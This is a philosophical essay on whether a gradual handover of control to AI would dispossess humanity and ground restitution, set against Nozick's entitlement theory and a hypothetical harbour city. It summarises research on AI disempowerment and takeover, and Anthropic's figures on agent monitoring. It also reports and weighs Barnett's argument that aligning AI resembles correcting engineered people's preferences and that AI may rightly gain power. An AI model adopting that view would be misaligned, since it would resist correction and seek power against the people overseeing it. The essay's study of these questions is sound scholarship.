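# Whether handing control to AI step by step would dispossess humanity

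## How control could pass to AI without being seized

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through the step-by-step adoption of artificial intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an alternative to the more familiar picture of AI risk, in which a system deceives its makers and then seizes power. In the gradual case, no system has to rebel and nobody has to plan the outcome. Firms, ministries and households each hand over some decisions for reasons that seem good to them at the time, until people no longer control their society.

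A loss of this kind raises a question about entitlement as well as safety. Dispossession means losing something one was entitled to through a process that did not validly transfer it, as when a forger sells a house behind its owner's back. Restitution means giving back the thing lost, or what somebody gained from it. If humanity lost control gradually, would it have been dispossessed, so that people could claim control back, or would it have given control up validly, as a seller does a house, and kept no claim? Very little published work addresses this question. Writers on AI have mostly asked how humanity might lose control and how bad that would be, while the philosophers who worked out what makes a transfer valid were writing about land, goods and governments.

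Kulveit and colleagues deliberately do not claim that a gradual loss of control would wrong humanity. In a footnote, they say they are not arguing about whether the societal systems they describe are ethical or just. They use "alignment" to mean how far a system, whether a piece of software or a whole economy, satisfies what people want, and they ask only whether that alignment will last. They do call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, but that is a judgement about how much people would lose. People can suffer a great loss without having a claim against anyone, as when drought ruins a farmer.

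### Why societies have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large social systems serve people for two reasons. People steer the systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff offices. They think this need matters more than the steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If machines come to do the work better and more cheaply, the systems will no longer need people, and people will lose much of their ability to steer them, since striking, for example, gives workers no leverage over an employer who can do without them.

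Labour has received around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US GDP, so firms produce roughly what working people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into more complex work. An AI system that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave them much less work to move into, and by default money would stop flowing mainly to workers. "Gradual Disempowerment" also predicts "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people, and people stop training themselves, for work they think machines will soon take. This would make the process hard to reverse, since the skills needed to do the work without machines could be lost before machines had fully replaced them.

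The paper treats culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas and practices compete to spread. Until now they have needed human carriers, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can produce, pass on and select cultural material themselves. The evidence for this is thin. The main example is "Sydney", the volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users publicised it, their posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies then adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The paper concedes that Sydney did little harm.

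States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and the paper adopts the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's view that this dependence did much to make governments responsive. Its evidence that governments respond less when they depend less on citizens is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a responsive democracy, although it still needs its people as workers and officials. AI could remove several kinds of dependence at once, including a government's need for soldiers who might refuse an order.

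Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy state would rescue a failing economy, or the other way round. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI firms and pays every citizen an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the state for their living. The state no longer depends on them for revenue, so their weakness has shifted from the market to politics.

The paper argues from mechanisms by which humans could lose influence and does not measure any influence already lost. It recommends developing measures such as the AI share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

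"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, perhaps more than they have now, but their share of influence shrinks. Crime may fall and public services may improve. Elections continue, but the important decisions no longer depend on them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy, or live under laws they cannot follow without a machine's help.

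Restitution is harder to claim for relative disempowerment, because the claimant looks well off. Kulveit and colleagues compare human culture in an AI-dominated world to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. They use the comparison only to describe influence. Many of those peoples also hold that others wrongfully took their land and authority and still owe it back, and a vibrant culture does not settle that claim.

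### Three routes

Control could pass to AI by different routes with the same result, and whether anyone has been wronged may depend on the route. Three routes need separate treatment because they differ in how far people consented to the handover, a distinction Kulveit and colleagues do not draw.

One way is by agreed handover, in which people with authority over a decision knowingly pass it to an AI system, as when a ministry votes to let software allocate its housing. The consequences depend on the terms and on whether those people had the right to give the decision away. The terms may make the handover temporary or permanent, but the two can look the same for years.

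Adoption under competition is different because those who refuse face a penalty they did not set. The paper expects companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control, and possibly to fail. It expects states to face the same pressure from rival states. AI developers describe their own position in similar terms. In the June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that having the option to slow frontier development would be good for the world, and that it expects it would slow down if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. In its view, a pause by one laboratory alone would change who leads but accomplish much less. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Theories of voluntariness differ on whether a choice made under such pressure binds the person who makes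 it.

The last route is acquiescence, in which people fail to object to a loss when they could have, without anyone needing to decide anything. For example, a bank automates its loan decisions, then its complaints desk. Customers let this happen because each change is small or because they never quite notice, and sometimes they notice and go along anyway. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once much of social life runs through AI systems, a person who opts out loses touch with everyone who has not.

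Real cases will mix these routes. For example, a hospital board may vote openly for a system that it could not realistically refuse, while its patients say nothing.

### How far delegation had gone by autumn 2026

Some of the most detailed figures concern Anthropic's own work. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's filing to go public put Claude's share of code contributions in September at more than 90 per cent. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the filing does not define a contribution or say how much of the code goes live without human changes, and that the company warns in it that no third party has verified several of its metrics. The two figures do not form a trend, because the May figure counts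 lines merged to production, and Anthropic's leaders had already put the share at 90 per cent or more when they included scripts and experimental code.

Writing code to someone else's specification is a fairly limited form of delegation. Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). The estimate for August 2026 was 26 per cent, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. The estimate rests on internal records, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

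The figures on supervision may matter more to the question of control. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors check their actions and, as Raj reports, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human.

Anthropic remains in control. Its staff still choose the goals, and the company could withdraw any of these powers tomorrow, though its output would fall sharply. It also sells the product whose use it is reporting, and it works with AI far more intensively than most organisations do, so its numbers are weak evidence about town councils or families. They do show that an organisation can go from delegating almost none of a core task to delegating most of it in under two years.

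### The harbour city

In a hypothetical harbour city, control passes to AI step by step over ten years. In the first year, one freight firm lets an AI system choose its routes and set its prices. The firm wins business, and by the fourth year every other freight firm there has done the same or closed.

The council votes openly to hand AI systems the berth schedule, then the drafting of port rules, then most of the annual budget. Each resolution lets the council withdraw the power at six months' notice. Households never vote on any of it. Their energy contracts, loans, school places and news pass to automated management as each comes up for renewal. They are notified and can opt out, but few people read the notices and even fewer opt out. Nobody lies or breaks a law. By the tenth year the last human harbour planner has retired, the port handles twice the cargo, and the average resident is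 much richer.

Then opinion turns, and a clear majority votes in a city referendum to take the decisions back. About a fifth of the voters were children, or lived elsewhere, when the first resolution passed. No machine resists them. The council gives its six months' notice, then discovers that nobody on its staff can draw up a berth schedule and no lawyer can master the port rules. Its revenue comes from automated traffic that would move up the coast within a week. Most of the freight firms' customers are now automated buyers that drop any seller who takes an hour to answer. Families who opt out cannot get credit. After a year the council lets the notice lapse.

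Kulveit and colleagues describe a national version of this ending, in which people still hold sovereignty in name and vote for what they prefer, but citizens and even politicians no longer control the high-level decisions. In the harbour city, the council handed over control by agreement, the freight firms under competitive pressure, and the households by acquiescence. Its people are disempowered in the relative sense, because they have less say than before even though they have more money.

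One of two competing verdicts on the city is that its people have been dispossessed. They were entitled to govern their port and their own affairs, and nothing in those ten years validly transferred that right. The council lent powers it had no authority to give away permanently. The firms had no real alternative, and the households' silence was not consent. The citizens may therefore demand control back, and anyone who obstructs them prolongs a wrong.

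According to the rival view, citizens and their representatives transferred control to AI through a long series of choices, each within their rights. This reasoning owes most to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a holding is just if it arose through just steps, whatever the overall pattern of holdings. On this view, the citizens may regret the outcome, as people regret selling a house too cheaply, and they can bargain for control or try to buy it back, but they cannot claim it as theirs.

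Restitution is owed for a wrong, not for a bad outcome alone, so it depends on whether the city was dispossessed or validly transferred control. If the city was dispossessed, its new wealth does not settle the matter, because paying for something taken without consent does not make it a purchase. If the transfer was valid, taking control back by force would deprive its current holders, perhaps the suppliers and their shareholders, of something rightfully theirs, and the citizens would owe them restitution. The verdict also decides whether those who profited from the handover or the residents who want to undo it should pay the high cost of retraining planners and running a slower port.

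A claim to restitution therefore fails unless it meets several conditions. The citizens must have held something that a person or a people can hold. They must not have lost it through a valid transfer, and a transfer is invalid if the choice was defective or the person who made it had no right to. Some would add that a series of valid steps does not make a valid transfer if the total result is unacceptable. Somebody must also owe the remedy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. The port's systems might be so entangled that no person, company or machine can now set a goal for the harbour and reach it. The citizens would then have lost control, but nobody would have it to give back.

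## The argument that nothing was taken

The verdict that the harbour city's people gave control away validly rests on a theory that Nozick set out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He was writing about property and the limits of the state, and any application to AI is somebody else's. He states his entitlement theory as a rule with three clauses:

- A person who acquires an unowned thing in a just way is entitled to it.
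- A person who receives a thing by a just transfer, from somebody entitled to it, is entitled to it.
- Nobody is entitled to anything except through repeated use of these two clauses.

The rule is recursive. Ana is entitled to her boat if she got it by a just transfer from a seller who was entitled to it. The seller's entitlement depends on the same two conditions, as does that of each earlier owner, back to somebody who built the boat from materials that were hers to use. If somebody stole the boat along the way, it is not Ana's, even if she paid for it honestly, and a further principle, which Nozick calls rectification, covers what should happen as a result.

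Nozick argues that just transfers lead from a just situation only to just ones, much as valid steps in logic lead from true premises only to true conclusions. He also points out that the comparison fails in one respect. A conclusion is true if it could have been derived from true premises, but a person isn't entitled to something merely because others could have handed it over. A thief has no right to the goods he stole, even though his victims could have given them to him.

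Under this rule, a society's justice depends only on its history, so a snapshot cannot establish it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Eric Mack imagines three people with incomes of 4, 22 and 13. Someone who cares only about total income would prefer this to an alternative of 12, 10 and 9. But suppose the first person is the slave of the second, who employs the third as overseer. No one could tell this from the incomes alone. By the same reasoning, a description of the harbour city in its tenth year, with its rich residents and powerless council, does not show whether anyone dispossessed the residents.

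### A million quarters

Nozick's best-known argument for judging a distribution by its history starts from whatever distribution of money the reader thinks fairest, which he calls D1. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every ticket to his team's home games. Over a season, a million people come, and each drops a quarter into a box with Chamberlain's name on it. He ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has, and the new distribution, D2, no longer fits the pattern the reader preferred.

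Nozick asks how D2 could be unjust. The fans were entitled to their quarters under D1 and chose to spend them on basketball when they could have bought candy bars. People who stayed home still have their original shares, which were fair by assumption. If D2 is unjust, the injustice must have arisen at some step, and none of the steps seems unjust.

Spafford (2023), in *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements*, distinguishes several arguments that philosophers have found in this example. One is that preserving D1 would mean constantly stopping people from spending their money, or taking it back from whoever they paid. Another is that giving people a share includes letting them dispose of it, so whatever they do with it must also be just. A third, which Spafford takes from Mack's reading of Nozick, is that anyone who calls an outcome unjust has to identify the event that made it so.

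That demand applies easily to the harbour city. The first freight firm was free to choose its routing software, and its rivals were free to copy it. The council voted in public, and the households could have opted out. A defender of the handover can ask the critic to name the year the wrong took place. Under the entitlement theory, the critic cannot pick the tenth year just because people had lost so much by then.

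John Rawls, whose theory of justice was Nozick's main target, replied that people earn their entitlements under public rules, which include taxes. If those rules tax a windfall like Chamberlain's $250,000 at 70 per cent, he was only ever entitled to $75,000, and collecting the rest takes nothing that was his. Mack answers on Nozick's behalf that the rules would have to keep changing as the economy changed, so people could not rely on them. Rawls's point may still help the citizens. A supplier that took over the berth schedule knew that the council could withdraw the power at six months' notice, so it cannot complain of theft when the council gives notice.

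Spafford identifies a different weakness, which is that the Chamberlain example works only if the fans fully own their quarters, including the right to transfer them. A critic who denies that people own their shares in this way can accept D1 and object to D2 without contradiction. People hold votes, for example, but may not sell them. The question of where the injustice came in therefore loses much of its force when the holder never had the right to transfer what changed hands.

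### A state that nobody founded

Nozick tells two stories in which power over people, rather than money, builds up through innocent steps, and he draws quite different conclusions from them.

In one story, people begin without a government. Each may enforce their own rights, but doing so is dangerous and tiring, so they hire protection agencies. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the agencies either fight or agree on a judge. Fighting leaves one agency dominant, at least within its own area, while agreement produces a common system of courts. Customers also leave weaker agencies, which can do little to protect them against a stronger agency's clients. In the end, nearly everyone in the territory comes under one system.

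A few people still prefer to enforce their own rights. The dominant agency forbids them to use unreliable methods against its clients, since they might punish the innocent. The ban leaves some of them less able to protect themselves, and Nozick thinks the agency must compensate them, most naturally by protecting them cheaply or free. By then the agency controls the use of force in the territory and protects everyone in it, so Nozick counts it as a minimal state. The customers were only buying security, and the state arose, in his words, "gradually and imperceptibly". He calls this an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith, because it explains something that looks designed without supposing that anyone designed it.

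Nozick also considers people who foresee the state and do not want it. Even if everyone were an anarchist, each person would gain by hiring an agency, and one person's refusal would not stop the state from forming. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar trap for companies that see the danger in ceding control to AI and do it anyway. Nozick thinks that people who object to the state still may not forbid others to hire an agency. In his view, if an act is harmless unless the person later decides to do wrong, others may not prohibit it merely because it makes that decision more likely.

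Nozick compares this to war. A country may strike a neighbour that is about to attack it, but not one that is only growing stronger, even if the chance of war is the same. Nozick admits that those who hold back may be too weak to resist if the wrong comes. He still thinks they must hold back, so long as the others have good reasons for what they are doing and have not committed themselves to any later wrong.

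On this principle, a harbour resident who saw in the second year where the city was heading had no right to stop a freight firm from buying software. But Nozick does let people prohibit an act that creates a high enough risk of violating someone's rights if the harm could follow without the agent doing anything more. A contract that a firm can cancel next year is harmless in his sense. It is less clear that he would protect putting a system in charge irreversibly, because the people who installed it would have no later decision to make. The system might make further decisions, but Nozick had in mind later decisions by the same agent, and his principle gives little guidance about a machine that the agent can no longer control.

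### Everyone ruled by everyone

The other story is "Demoktesis", a word Nozick coined for ownership of the people, by the people and for the people. It begins in a society with a minimal state, where some people decide to sell shares in themselves to raise money. Each of them draws up a long list of the separate rights she has over her own life, such as the right to choose her occupation or what to read, and puts some of these rights up for sale.

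At first people buy these shares as a joke. Then buyers notice that some rights would be useful, such as the right to decide what drugs another person may take, how much of his income goes to which purposes, and when he must fight. Some sellers find that one person or a small group has bought everything they sold, and they feel considerably oppressed. Nozick says this domination is not unjust, because it arose by voluntary exchange from a situation that was not unjust. Some people still find it intolerable, so new sellers limit how many shares any one buyer may hold.

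As ownership of these rights spreads, people constantly attend shareholders' meetings, sometimes about matters as small as one person's hairstyle. Finally everyone trades shares for three days, until each person owns exactly one share in each right over every person, including themselves. A single meeting then decides everything for everybody. Attendance soon becomes unmanageable, so only people who can cast at least 100,000 votes may take part, and the rest give them their proxies.

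The shareholders regard the system as perfectly fair, and the arithmetic seems to support their view. In a society of N people, a newcomer signs over full ownership of herself, divided into N shares. In return she receives a 1/N share in each of the N people, including herself, which also adds up to ownership of one whole person (N × 1/N = 1). But in a society of a thousand, other people now have 999 of the thousand votes on how she lives.

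A few young people refuse to sign. Some board members claim that the refusers consented tacitly by growing up under the corporation's protection, but hardly anyone accepts this. The corporation then offers to let them leave, although the only place beyond its territory is Mars, where no settlement has lasted more than six months. Nozick concludes that the result is recognisably a modern democratic state.

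Dispersing the shares changed who held power over each person but not the amount of that power. Nozick's thought experiment *Tale of the Slave* makes the same point. A master hands his power over a slave to 10,000 people under a contract he cannot withdraw from. They now hold that power jointly, and may well be kinder than the old master. Likewise, a harbour resident whose life depends on hundreds of unconnected systems answers to nobody in particular, but she may control no more of her life than if a single company ran everything.

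*Redistribution and the Growth of the State* (2023), a guide to this part of Nozick's book from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, says the story reveals how the subtle growth of government power inevitably leads to rights violations. That reading fits Nozick's view of real governments, which he thinks violate rights whenever they do more than a minimal state would. But it does not fit his story, which is disturbing because his own rules permit what happens in it. He presents each step as arguably unobjectionable and says outright that the resulting domination is not unjust.

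### Whether Nozick can have both stories

Nozick uses the protection story to defend the minimal state and Demoktesis to warn about the democratic one. Mack points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Nozick then needs to explain why an imaginary history in which no one is wronged should support the minimal state so much more strongly than the democratic one.

The best explanation is what the powerful party gains. Nozick thinks that everyone in a society without government may punish wrongdoers and resist unreliable punishment. The dominant agency has no special right to do these things, but only it is strong enough to do them effectively. In Demoktesis, the shareholders gain powers to tax and conscript they never had before, and only a sale could have given them those powers. Real citizens have made no such sale, so the story cannot make a real government legitimate, just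 as an imaginary gift cannot make a thief the owner of what he stole.

So Nozick can keep both stories, but he would then have to accept the outcome if people really had sold themselves off share by share. He could call it intolerable and try to talk others out of it, but nobody would have a claim to undo it.

Mack raises two problems for the protection story. Nozick lets the dominant agency override the rights of independent enforcers if it compensates them, but Mack notes that elsewhere in the book Nozick treats a right to something as a right to decide what happens to it, which payment alone cannot override. Mack also doubts that a state's origins should matter so much. He imagines a gang that seizes a powerful coercive apparatus, the product of many years of murder and plunder, then has a sudden change of heart and uses it only to protect people's rights. The legitimacy of the resulting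 state seems to depend mainly on how it behaves now. Defenders of AI control could likewise judge the port's systems by how well they run the port, but then they would have given up the argument that control passed by just steps.

If a supplier in the harbour city now has authority over residents' lives that it did not have before, the handover resembles Demoktesis and needs a real agreement from the residents or from someone entitled to act for them. Without one, a defender of the handover can fall back on the protection story, but that story shows only how one party can end up with nearly all the effective power without anybody violating a right. The party gains no new authority over anyone. For example, a supermarket can gradually come to dominate a town as people choose to shop there, but the town still has every right to open a market.

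Nozick also declines to say that people agreed to the state that emerged from their separate purchases. He remarks that if every pattern produced by separate choices counted as a compact, the traffic on a state's roads on a given day would count as one too. The harbour city's residents made thousands of small choices, and each may bind the person who made it, but it does not follow that they chose the result.

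### Peaceful disempowerment

Among people writing about AI, the researcher Matthew Barnett comes closest to making this argument. He challenges a common assumption in discussions of AI risk, that preventing human disempowerment is the same as securing a good future. He thinks this treats two very different outcomes as one. In violent disempowerment, AI systems attack or destroy people. In peaceful disempowerment, people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, while humans and AI systems go on living together and cooperating.

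Barnett does not count a case as peaceful if AI systems later turn hostile, or subvert legal and political processes so completely that people lose all their rights. He also excludes cases in which machines heat the atmosphere until humans die, even as a side effect, or steal humanity's wealth and leave people dramatically poorer. The harbour city seems to count as peaceful by this standard, since its residents are richer and nobody has attacked or robbed them.

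He argues that such a decline need not hurt anyone much, borrowing a comparison with the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Over one or two centuries they lost their dominance, sometimes violently. But most of the new wealth did not come at their expense, and many did well by investing in industry. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people who overtook them did so largely by earning wages and profits. If AI systems remain property, their earnings go to their owners, and the harbour city's residents will have lost influence to other humans. If the systems own what they earn, they may have to compete with cheap copies of themselves and earn little more than their running costs.

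Barnett's moral argument is that it is wrong to discriminate against a sufficiently sophisticated mind because it runs on silicon rather than neurons. People accept that children grow up, gain legal freedoms and sometimes become powerful, and he sees no good reason to deny the same to an AI with the relevant mental capacities. He asks readers to imagine humans who are genetically engineered to serve their parents and have their own preferences corrected as defects. Most people would find that horrifying, and he thinks people often propose something similar when they talk about aligning AI. The argument depends largely on whether future systems will have minds of this kind, which Barnett expects, though he concedes that consciousness is a complex topic.

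Because AI systems' behaviour is harder to predict than that of young adults, he favours extending the systems' freedoms gradually and restricting systems that prove dangerous, as the law restricts violent people. He also argues that AI systems that can pursue their goals within the law have a reason to stay within it, while systems that people treat as property may see no way to get what they want except by force.

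Nozick and Barnett could reach the same verdict on a peaceful handover for different reasons. Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that outcomes are better the more they satisfy preferences, whereas Nozick held that rights limit what people may do even for the sake of a better outcome. Barnett's argument is mainly about whether AI systems are fit to hold power. Under Nozick's entitlement theory, what matters is whether they acquired it properly, and being fit to hold it would not establish that.

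### If the handover was valid

If a handover met both tests, the new holders would be fit to have control and would have received it by just transfers. Taking it back by force would then wrong them, even if the citizens who did so had good intentions or were a large majority. The citizens would be expropriating the new holders, whether those were companies or AI systems of the kind Barnett expects. They would also be subjecting the AI systems to a rule they had done nothing to deserve.

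Some attempts to recover control would not be a use of force in this sense. The council could give the notice that its resolutions allow, and households could stop renewing their contracts. The citizens could build a rival port or offer to buy the old one back. But they could not, without using force, seize systems they had sold outright or cancel a contract by decree when its terms did not allow it.

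The theory permits opponents of the handover very few ways to resist it. In the early years, each step is harmless on its own, and under Nozick's principle about growing power they may not block it. By the time the steps have added up to something they could object to, the new holders are entitled to what they have. Throughout, the residents could argue, plead with one another and choose which firms to buy from, but this might achieve nothing in a city where every firm that hesitates goes out of business.

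Nozick's discussion of risk would give them more room. He allows the community to forbid some actions that might harm other people if it compensates those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. A city could perhaps forbid the riskier uses of AI on those terms. This covers danger from the systems themselves, such as a scheduling program that might send two tankers into the same channel, but not a supplier's growing power by itself.

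### The rolling pin

All this assumes that the steps were just, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Nozick had made it far too easy for a step to count as just. Cohen understood Nozick's just steps to be human actions that are free of injustice. In Cohen's example, a rolling pin rolls out of one person's kitchen, down a hill and into a neighbour's. The neighbour, who had lost a similar pin, mistakes this one for his own and keeps it. Nobody has stolen or lied, so by that standard the neighbour now owns the pin, which is absurd.

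Mack replies that Cohen has misread the theory. A holding is just only if it came about in a way that was permissible and also conferred title, making the thing the recipient's own. The pin's journey was permissible but did not confer title. Mack suggests that transferring title requires some sort of informed and voluntary interaction between the two people. He concedes that Nozick is partly to blame for the confusion, because Nozick never says what makes a transfer valid and leaves readers to rely on their intuitions.

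The reply saves the entitlement theory but limits how far a defender of the harbour city can rely on it. The defender can no longer settle the matter by asking critics to name the year in which somebody did wrong. A critic can admit that nobody did wrong in any of the ten years and still ask in which year title passed. Likewise, the neighbour did nothing wrong when he picked up the rolling pin, but he has to give it back once he learns whose it is.

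Agreed handovers can meet this test. When the council voted to pass the berth schedule to an AI system, it knew what it was handing over, to whom and on what terms. If the council had the right to do so, the supplier gained whatever the resolution gave it. Each resolution kept a right of withdrawal, so the supplier gained the use of a power rather than the power itself. A resolution without that clause might have given it more. The freight firms also signed their contracts knowingly. It is harder to say whether they signed voluntarily, although Nozick's account counts a fairly wide range of choices as voluntary.

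Control lost by drift looks much more like the rolling pin. A household that renewed its energy contract may have agreed to let a program set its heating, but it was never asked to give up its say over how the city supplies energy, and it never agreed to. No single exchange was about control of the city. The household lost its say because thousands of others renewed too, the council let its own expertise lapse, and eventually no one was left who could overrule the program.

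Nozick assumes that his rules for transfer also cover giving something up without passing it to anyone in particular, as when somebody leaves an old chair on the pavement for whoever wants it. A defender could argue that the households abandoned control in this way and that the port's systems, or the firms that own them, then acquired it. But abandoning something is an act, and the person doing it usually knows what they are giving up, so people who never noticed that their say was shrinking did not abandon it.

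The renewal notices complicate the comparison because they gave the households some warning. Somebody who watches her rolling pin roll away and says nothing has a weaker claim to it than somebody who was asleep. A society might have a convention that silence after a clear notice counts as a transfer, and Mack allows that convention may help to decide which procedures confer title. But the defender would have to show that the harbour city had such a convention and that it covered control of the city as well as the heating. The defender also could not easily rely on Nozick, who comments that tacit consent "isn't worth the paper it's not written on" when the board in his story claims that the young people have tacitly consented.

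## Whether control is something humanity owned and an AI could receive

Ownership can be transferred only if someone holds it and someone else can receive it. Both conditions can clearly be met for a boat. It is less clear that they can be met for control of a harbour city, because "control" covers several things. The residents had all of them, but had a right to only some.

### Power over people and power to act

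In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. A person has power over someone else to the extent that she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do, and power to achieve her own ends to the extent that she can choose among a wide range of actions. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach sets training and picks positions with the team's consent and for the team's good. Bales calls illegitimate power over others "domination".

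Anyone who dominates must dominate somebody, so when one party gains power over others, another party loses. But a party can gain power to act without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and her patients can do more as well. More capable AI systems therefore do not by themselves show that people have lost anything. Bales thinks the simple argument from AI's gain to humanity's loss confuses the two kinds of power.

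Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, and he sets aside the case in which the world merely becomes too complicated for people to steer, but his terms still fit the harbour city. Most residents have gained power to act, since they are richer and can do more with their lives. Collectively, they have lost the power to run their port because none of them knows how. The firms behind the credit and energy systems have also gained power over them. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes such power illegitimate, but he says it probably depends partly on whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people subject to it. A lending system that can shut a family out, and that no council can overrule in practice, seems to meet that condition even if it treats most families well.

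Bales uses a separate word, disenfranchisement, for the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The harbour city is a small example. But the word does not imply that the people who lost influence had a right to it. Humanity would be disenfranchised in his sense even if a single human dictator had previously made all the decisions, and Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control.

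### What the residents held

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers were using the word "right" for several different legal relations. Three of them matter here:

- Ana has a *claim* that Ben leave her boat alone if Ben owes her a duty to leave it alone.
- Ana has a *liberty* to fish in the bay if she owes nobody a duty not to. Other people need not leave her any fish.
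- Ana has a *legal power* if she can change somebody's legal position by an act of her own, as she does when she sells the boat or makes a will.

Of the three, only a claim means that someone else owes a duty. So to show that the residents were wronged, a critic has to find a claim that someone breached.

Ownership of property combines all three relations, and the residents kept most of their property, including their houses and savings. The freight firms that closed lost their businesses, but nobody took their lorries without paying.

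Political authority consists mainly of legal powers, such as the council's power to make port rules and the voters' power to replace the council. The city still has all of these powers in the tenth year. The council could pass a valid port rule tonight, but it would have no practical effect. The council is like a landlord who has title to a house but cannot get in because the tenant has changed the locks. This counts against the claim that the citizens transferred their authority, since the council only lent its use, on terms that let it take the use back.

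It also creates a problem for the critic, because a legal power does not oblige anyone to help its holder use it. A man has the power to make a will, for example, but strangers have no duty to give him a pen. Similarly, the harbour planners who retired had no duty to the city to stay, and the automated buyers have no duty to wait an hour for its answer. The critic therefore also needs to claim that somebody had a duty to keep the city's powers usable. The most plausible candidate is the council, which held those powers for the residents' benefit and let its own expertise lapse.

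The case that people hold bargaining strength by right is weaker still. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI that replaces labour will reduce society's incentives to care about people while making existing powers more effective and more entrenched. Losing bargaining strength could be the most serious of the residents' losses, because it affects whether they can defend everything else. But a docker's right to strike is a liberty to stop work, which he keeps even if employers no longer need him, and they have no duty to need him.

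Relative influence, which Hohfeld's scheme does not include, is a share of a total, so it can shrink because the total grows. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People would have almost no say in civilisation as a whole, though nobody would have taken anything from them. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call that disempowerment.

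### Lost custom and lost rank

English law has long held that a trader has no right to his customers. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school in the same town and forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court accepted that they had lost money but awarded them no damages. Lawyers call this *damnum absque injuria*, loss without legal injury. If courts compensated such losses, a new shop would owe damages to every shop it took customers from.

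The doctrine covers a good deal of what happened in the harbour. The first freight firm took its rivals' customers by charging less, and a human worker who loses her job to a better system is in the schoolmasters' position. But the doctrine protects only fair competition. About three centuries after the Gloucester case, Chief Justice Holt used the same example to say that a schoolmaster could sue a man who frightened his pupils away with guns. Nobody lied in the harbour city, but a supplier that won the port's business by lying about its system could not rely on the Gloucester case.

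Landed aristocrats, whose decline Barnett compares to humanity's, suffered a loss of this kind on a much larger scale. Beren, who blogs about AI, uses them in the post *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) to answer people who think humanity will stay in charge of an AI economy because it will own the capital. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost their dominance, in many countries peacefully.

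Beren argues that landowners lost their share of the economy partly because factories and railways were new kinds of capital with far higher returns than land, and newcomers built many of them. Landowners understood farming but did not know what a factory would earn on a given site, so they could not charge a rent that captured the site's full value. Some of the gain always went to the industrialists, who reinvested it. Beren models this as a geometric decline. If the old owners keep a fraction *k* of their share in each round of growth, they hold *k*ⁿ of the economy after *n* rounds. With *k* at 99 per cent, their share halves in 69 rounds. With *k* at 50 per cent, which Beren thinks is closer to the historical figure or even generous, about 3 per cent remains after five. In the model, wealth moves only one way, whereas landowners also bought railway shares and married industrialists' daughters.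 It still shows how a class could lose nearly its whole share of an economy while its members grew richer in absolute terms.

Barnett replied to Beren that the aristocracy was made up of individuals, many of whom gained from industry, and was never a single party with a common interest in keeping its dominance. This matters for ownership as well as welfare. A duke owned his estate, but no duke owned the dominance of dukes, so industrialists could not take it from them. Barnett thinks humans likewise do not own humanity's dominance.

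Other readers doubted that the history was so gentle. When one reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, another replied that this counts only the survivors. He quoted figures showing that nobles made up 3 to 4 million of the 170 to 190 million people in eighteenth-century Europe, far more than the titled families who still live well. A third listed the French royals, the Qing dynasty and Native American chiefs as counterexamples, and said that conquest and land reform were typical of industrialising countries.

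Their objection matters because it separates two losses that the analogy treats as one. Some nobles lost rank to people with better businesses, while others had their land confiscated. In 1825 France voted to compensate people for land that the revolutionary government had seized and sold, but not for their lost standing. The same distinction would apply fairly easily to AI. A resident whose savings an AI system had drained could complain of theft, even if the wider decline was peaceful, but a resident who had merely become less important could not.

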